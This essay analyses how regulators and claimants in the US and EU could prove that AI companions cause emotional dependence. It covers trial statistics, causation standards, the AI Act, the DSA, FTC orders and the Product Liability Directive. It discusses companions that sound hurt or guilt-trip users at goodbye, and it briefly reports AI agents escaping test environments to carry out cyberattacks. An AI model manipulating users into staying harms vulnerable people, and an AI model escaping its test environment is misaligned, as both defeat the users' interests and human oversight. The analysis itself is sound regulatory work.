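Suppose a company has two versions of an AI companion that are identical except that one sounds hurt when users say goodbye. In this invented example, 3% of people who use that version become seriously dependent over a year, compared with 2% of people who use the other.

Researchers planning a trial usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which they call 80% power. They also accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is no difference. The number of people they need in each group is roughly

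n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.03, n is about 3,800, so the trial needs about 7,600 people for a year, and more if some drop out. The four-week trial of warm and cold models had 2,028 people across five versions. With 1,000 people in each group, a trial would have only about a 30% chance of detecting the rise, so a company that ran one and found nothing would have shown very little.

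The 5% significance level is a scientific convention, and none of these laws requires it. In Matrixx v. Siracusano (2011), a case about what a drug company had to tell its investors, the US Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance a strict requirement, partly because doctors and regulators often act on weaker evidence of causation. A trial that narrowly misses significance can still support a regulator's case, especially if company records point the same way.

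The rates in the example are high for a general assistant. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users show heightened attachment to it in a given week. If that rate also rose by half, to 0.225%, a trial would need about 52,000 people in each group. Academic researchers can't recruit that many, but a large provider could assign them within hours.

A smaller trial could work if researchers knew whom to study. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are lonely, and the hurt goodbyes affect only them. Five of the lonely users become dependent with the plain version, and 15 do with the hurt version. The other 900 users produce 15 dependent people either way, so the overall rate rises from 2% to 3%. Among lonely users, the rate triples from 5% to 15%, and a trial of lonely people alone needs only about 140 in each group. Researchers could run it ethically by removing the goodbyes for half of a group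 of existing users.

### Why one claimant may fail where a regulator succeeds

With the hurt version, 30 of every 1,000 users become dependent, and 20 of them would have become dependent anyway. The relative risk is 3% divided by 2%, or 1.5. If nothing else distinguishes one dependent user from another, the chance that the hurt goodbyes caused a particular person's dependence is (1.5 − 1) ÷ 1.5, or one third, which is less than the 50% an American court requires.

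This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The trial measured both rates without bias.
- The claimant faced the same risks as the average person in the trial.
- The hurt goodbyes never prevented anyone from becoming dependent.
- They did not speed up or worsen dependence that would have developed anyway.

If any of these is wrong, the answer can change a lot. Suppose the hurt goodbyes annoy some people into leaving, and so protect 5 of the 20 who would have become dependent on the plain version. Then only 15 of the 30 cases would have happened anyway, and the goodbyes caused the other 15. The goodbyes might also make someone dependent in February who would otherwise have become dependent in November. A one-year trial counts that person as a case in either group, so the calculation ignores the nine extra months of dependence.

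The second assumption matters most in practice, because individual claimants differ from the average user. If the goodbyes affect only lonely people, as in the smaller trial, they caused 10 of the 15 cases among lonely users, so there is a two-thirds chance that they caused a particular lonely claimant's case. A claimant who wasn't lonely would have no claim. Other personal evidence can also help, such as messages in which the user repeatedly tries to leave and stays after a plea.

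Without such evidence, a claimant usually needs a relative risk above 2. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1995), families claimed that a morning sickness drug had caused their children's birth defects. The Ninth Circuit held that their statistical evidence had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. By that test, all the dependent users in the main example would lose. If the companion had a million users, 30,000 would be dependent. The companion would have caused the dependence of 10,000 of them, but nobody could tell which 10,000. The company would pay nothing, but if all 30,000 won, it would pay for three times the harm it caused.

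A regulator doesn't have to identify the 10,000. It can argue that the hurt version makes more people dependent than the plain one and order the company to change it. One percentage point is also a lot of people for a popular service. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure of 159.1 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search function. One percent of that is about 1.6 million people, and even the smaller rise, from 0.15% to 0.225%, would add about 119,000.

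The provider would answer, as it might under the KIDS Act, that an extra risk of 1 in 100 does not make harm "reasonably likely" for any one user. The AI Act's ban on manipulation favours the regulator here because it covers harm to a "group of persons" as well as to an individual. The ban on exploiting vulnerability refers only to harm to a person, so the provider's argument is slightly stronger there.

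### What European authorities can demand

The provider holds much of the evidence. The European Commission's *Article 74*, the AI Act's market surveillance rule as amended in July 2026, applies the EU's general product-inspection powers to every AI system the Act covers. An authority can therefore require a chatbot's provider to hand over relevant documents, technical specifications and data on how the product works.

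Two stronger powers apply only to high-risk systems. Authorities can get full access to the data used to train and test these systems, and to their source code if everything else has proved insufficient. Goutbeek points out that AI companions are not in any of the Act's high-risk categories. Their exclusion could matter for dependence, because the conversations and ratings used in training may be the best evidence of what the system learned to exploit. A provider could argue that the Act would not grant access to training data specifically for high-risk systems if authorities could already demand it from any provider.

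The gap probably matters more at an earlier stage, when evidence is recorded. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep detailed technical documentation, monitor their systems after release and report serious incidents. It places no such duties on the provider of an AI companion, so a regulator with the power to demand documents may find that the company never wrote them.

The AI Office has more to work with. Besides ChatGPT, its remit under the European Commission's *Article 75* should include My AI, because Snapchat is a very large platform. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* sets out the office's new powers, several of which suit cases of unplanned dependence:

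- It can order a company to give it access to an AI system and explain how the system works, whether or not the system is high-risk.
- It can order the company to keep data and documents that it would otherwise delete.
- It can inspect business premises in the EU and question staff there.
- It can appoint outside experts, who could repeat a training experiment or reanalyse an A/B test.

The office can use many of these powers before it opens a formal investigation. A company may refuse a simple request for information, but it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. If the office requests the information by formal decision, it can also fine the company for an incomplete answer. The power to preserve data may be the most useful, since ordinary deletion policies can erase the evidence.

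The AI Office can't carry out inspections in California, where many of the people who decide how to train chatbots work. It can also use the evidence it collects only for the purposes of the AI Act, so a consumer authority investigating the same goodbyes would probably have to gather its own, even though it has less to prove. The law should let the two share evidence, with protection for private conversations.

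### Data for outside researchers

The Digital Services Act offers another way to get data. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties, which include assessing risks to minors and to users' mental wellbeing. Researchers vetted by the authorities will also be able to request data from OpenAI to study these risks and judge whether its precautions are adequate.

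It is uncertain how much of this covers the conversations that make people dependent. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, but most people use ChatGPT mainly for chat, which doesn't always involve a web search. They argue that chat could count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess. The argument is reasonable, since both functions share one interface and often one conversation. But OpenAI could reply that a user who says goodnight to ChatGPT is not using the search function.

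Researchers without vetting have a right only to data that are publicly accessible on the service, which excludes private conversations. Small companion apps remain outside the system altogether. *Enforcement spotlight* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, described this gap before ChatGPT's designation, which fills it for one product at most.

If researchers do gain access, they shouldn't need many transcripts. They could ask OpenAI how often signs of dependence appeared among users who received each version of an update, and how the rates differed between light and heavy users. These figures would be better evidence of causation than a large collection of sad conversations.

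### The FTC's information orders

The FTC (2025) voted 3–0 to issue orders in September 2025 requiring Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they make money from engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for negative effects on children and teenagers before and after release. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave them 45 days to respond.

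The answers could help establish foreseeability. A company that described careful monitoring would have trouble claiming later that it knew nothing about lonely users. One that admitted to having no tests would give the FTC evidence of carelessness, although the FTC doesn't have to prove carelessness to show that a practice is unfair. The answers are less likely to prove causation, because a company can report only the studies it has done.

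The FTC issued the orders for a study without a specific law enforcement purpose, although it can open cases later based on what it learns. The orders focused on minors and did not include Luka, which makes Replika. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports a separate investigation, which the FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026. The article links that investigation to wider concerns about AI safety, including AI agents that escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks, so it may be unrelated to dependence.

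### How the Product Liability Directive helps claimants

A person who sues in Europe will soon have better access to evidence under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, so companies may argue that an assistant first released before then is not covered. Claimants could reply that retraining has made it a new product, an argument that is stronger if the retraining created a risk the company had not assessed.

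The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after release. The maker's intentions do not matter. But compensation for psychological harm is limited to "medically recognised" damage. Since no diagnosis of AI dependence is generally accepted, a claimant would also need to prove a condition such as depression or an anxiety disorder.

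Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the product is defective. This makes it risky for the company to withhold an unfavorable A/B test. But the claimant must first persuade the court that the test is relevant, perhaps without knowing that it exists.

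The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the damage that occurred. Claimants will probably argue that the AI Act's bans are such rules, so that they can build on a regulator's finding. Evidence about a whole product line can also help. In Boston Scientific (C-503/13, 2015, discussed on Mondaq), the Court of Justice allowed courts to treat a pacemaker as defective because its product group failed unusually often, without proof that the particular device was faulty. By analogy, an experimental trial showing that an AI companion makes users dependent could help prove that it is defective for everyone.

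A court must presume causation in two situations. The first is when a product is defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The second is when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. In the main example, a chance of one third would hardly count as "likely", so the second presumption wouldn't help a claimant who had only statistics.

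The first presumption might help. If a court accepted that hurt goodbyes are a defect and that depression is typical of the harm they cause, it would presume that the defect caused the depression, and the company would have to rebut this. The company would then cite the same one-third figure to argue that something else was the more probable cause. It is unclear whether an average would be enough to rebut the presumption. If it were, the presumption would be of little help to people injured by a product that less than doubles a risk, so courts have a good reason to expect evidence about the individual.

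A provider can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is harder to prove than reasonable care. The provider in version A could not rely on its own ignorance, because published methods could have revealed the pattern. It also could not argue that the defect appeared only after release if a software update within its control caused the defect.

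### Who should have to look, and who should have to prove it

Many of these difficulties would shrink if providers had to test for dependence before release and monitor for it afterwards. The KIDS Act would require this for children, though small firms would be exempt from monitoring. *Tailored design, privacy rules drive latest US chatbot bill* (Whitford, 2026) reports that two Democrats in the US House of Representatives have proposed regular assessments of whether chatbots foster emotional dependence.

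A useful duty would require a large provider to check its A/B tests for signs of dependence, check heavy users separately, and keep the results for several years. If a law requires only an "assessment", a provider may submit a long document about its values.

Goutbeek proposes a broader duty of care that would apply whenever people use a system for emotional support, however it is marketed. Providers would involve clinical experts in design, monitor outcomes and direct users to professional care when necessary. He would also ban systems from making users feel guilty for saying goodbye, and require plans for shutting down a companion, since users can grieve its loss. Providers who don't want these duties would have to discourage health-related use. One risk of that option is that a company might train its assistant to change the subject whenever someone mentions being depressed.

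Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026), in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, prefer a duty that varies with the risk. It would apply to persuasive features that mainly serve engagement and could lead to overuse or compulsive habits. Providers would have to offer easy-to-use controls, with safe defaults where the risk justifies them. Busch, Fletcher and Ledger warn that intrusive rules could remove features that most people use responsibly, or drive vulnerable users to less safe, unregulated services. Apple, Snapchat and TikTok were among the project's supporters, but the warning is still plausible, because someone attached to a romantic AI companion may well look for another if a regulator makes the first one colder.

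Another proposal would shift the burden of proof to providers. If they had to disprove causation, they would nearly always lose, because nobody can show that a particular lonely person would have become dependent anyway. In the main example, the company would be liable for all 30 cases even though it caused only 10. It is fairer to require the regulator to prove that the product increases dependence, and then require the provider to prove that it took suitable precautions, since the provider chose those precautions and has the records of them. This rule would do little harm to a careful company, but a company that never looked for signs of dependence would have no evidence to offer.

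### Star ratings for companions

Independent testing could begin before a lawsuit. Goutbeek's model is Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, when EU law required only a basic frontal crash test. After the Rover 100 received one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. Later research found that injuries in five-star cars were 23% less likely to be serious than injuries in two-star cars. Some of that difference may come from who buys safer cars, but the ratings clearly changed what manufacturers built, even though Euro NCAP cannot punish anyone.

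A similar body could hold the same conversations with each AI companion and publish how each one handles goodbyes, flattery and crises. It could test in several languages, since a model that behaves well in English may be less safe in others. Some of the conversations would also need to be long. Goutbeek describes tests in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds. ChatGPT produced a suicide plan after 65 minutes, which a ten-minute test would have missed.

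Companions are harder to rate than cars in some respects. Engineers know fairly well how damage to a crash-test dummy relates to injury to a person, but nobody has established how replies to a simulated lonely user relate to dependence in a real one. The product may also change a week after the test. Companies could train their models on the published test conversations, so testers would have to keep some secret. Some people also want a companion that begs them to stay, whereas everyone wants to survive a crash. Ratings would probably influence parents and app stores more than users who are already attached.

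Even so, a rating body could start with conduct and leave dependence until researchers can measure it better. Outsiders can already test conduct, though providers can currently block them or forbid testing in their terms of service. Goutbeek proposes banning such obstruction. The ban would place little burden on companies, and it would be useful even if no ratings were ever issued.

### Studying patients

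Psychiatric patients may be among the people most at risk, but Goutbeek argues that EU rules on medical devices discourage research on these patients. Researchers running a clinical study of how a chatbot affects patients would have to treat it as a medical device, which requires registration and approval. Patients can use the same chatbot at home without either. He proposes that researchers be allowed to study how people use a system for their wellbeing if that use is lawful.

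An exemption makes most sense for studies that observe patients' existing use or remove a suspect feature, because these add little risk. But full medical scrutiny seems right for a study that gives suicidal patients a chatbot as a treatment. Ethics committees would have to approve both kinds of study. The exemption would fill only part of the evidence gap, since researchers have already run trials with ordinary adults and still don't know much about serious harm.

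### Privacy, errors and cost

Monitoring for dependence means analysing conversations that people often wouldn't show their families. Some users may confide less if they know they are monitored, including people who have nobody else to tell. The risk is smaller if the provider's software counts signs of dependence and the regulator receives only totals. A regulator could also send its own classifier to the provider, so that conversations never leave the provider's servers. Someone would still have to read a sample of conversations to check the software, preferably with the users' consent.

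The harm from false positives depends on how the results are used. If a company restricts flagged users' accounts or contacts their parents, every false positive affects someone who was not dependent. When a regulator compares two versions of a product, false positives tend to help the provider by making the difference between them look smaller. Suppose the classifier detects 90% of dependent users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. True dependence rates of 2% and 3% would then appear as about 2.8% and 3.7%. The relative risk would appear to be 1.3 instead of 1.5, and a trial would need about 6,200 people in each group instead of 3,800 to detect the difference. A regulator should therefore not be reassured by a small difference measured with a crude classifier.

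The cost of testing would be harder for small companies to bear. If each participant in the 7,600-person trial received €100, payments alone would come to €760,000, which a large provider could easily afford but which might put a small companion app out of business. Several small apps could share a study, or a public body could run one. The KIDS Act's exemption from monitoring goes too far, however, because a small company can have very dependent users. ITIF counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills in the United States. If each state required its own test for dependence, companies would pay to repeat work that one good test could do.

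If testing is voluntary, companies may also stop checking for harm. A provider that studies its lonely users and finds a problem creates evidence that a court can use against it, while a competitor that never checks can plead ignorance. Compulsory tests remove much of that advantage, as does a foreseeability standard that treats a failure to check as carelessness. Regulators could also count a study followed by a prompt correction as a precaution, and reduce the fine. They shouldn't offer immunity, because a company could then run a study and leave the problem unfixed.
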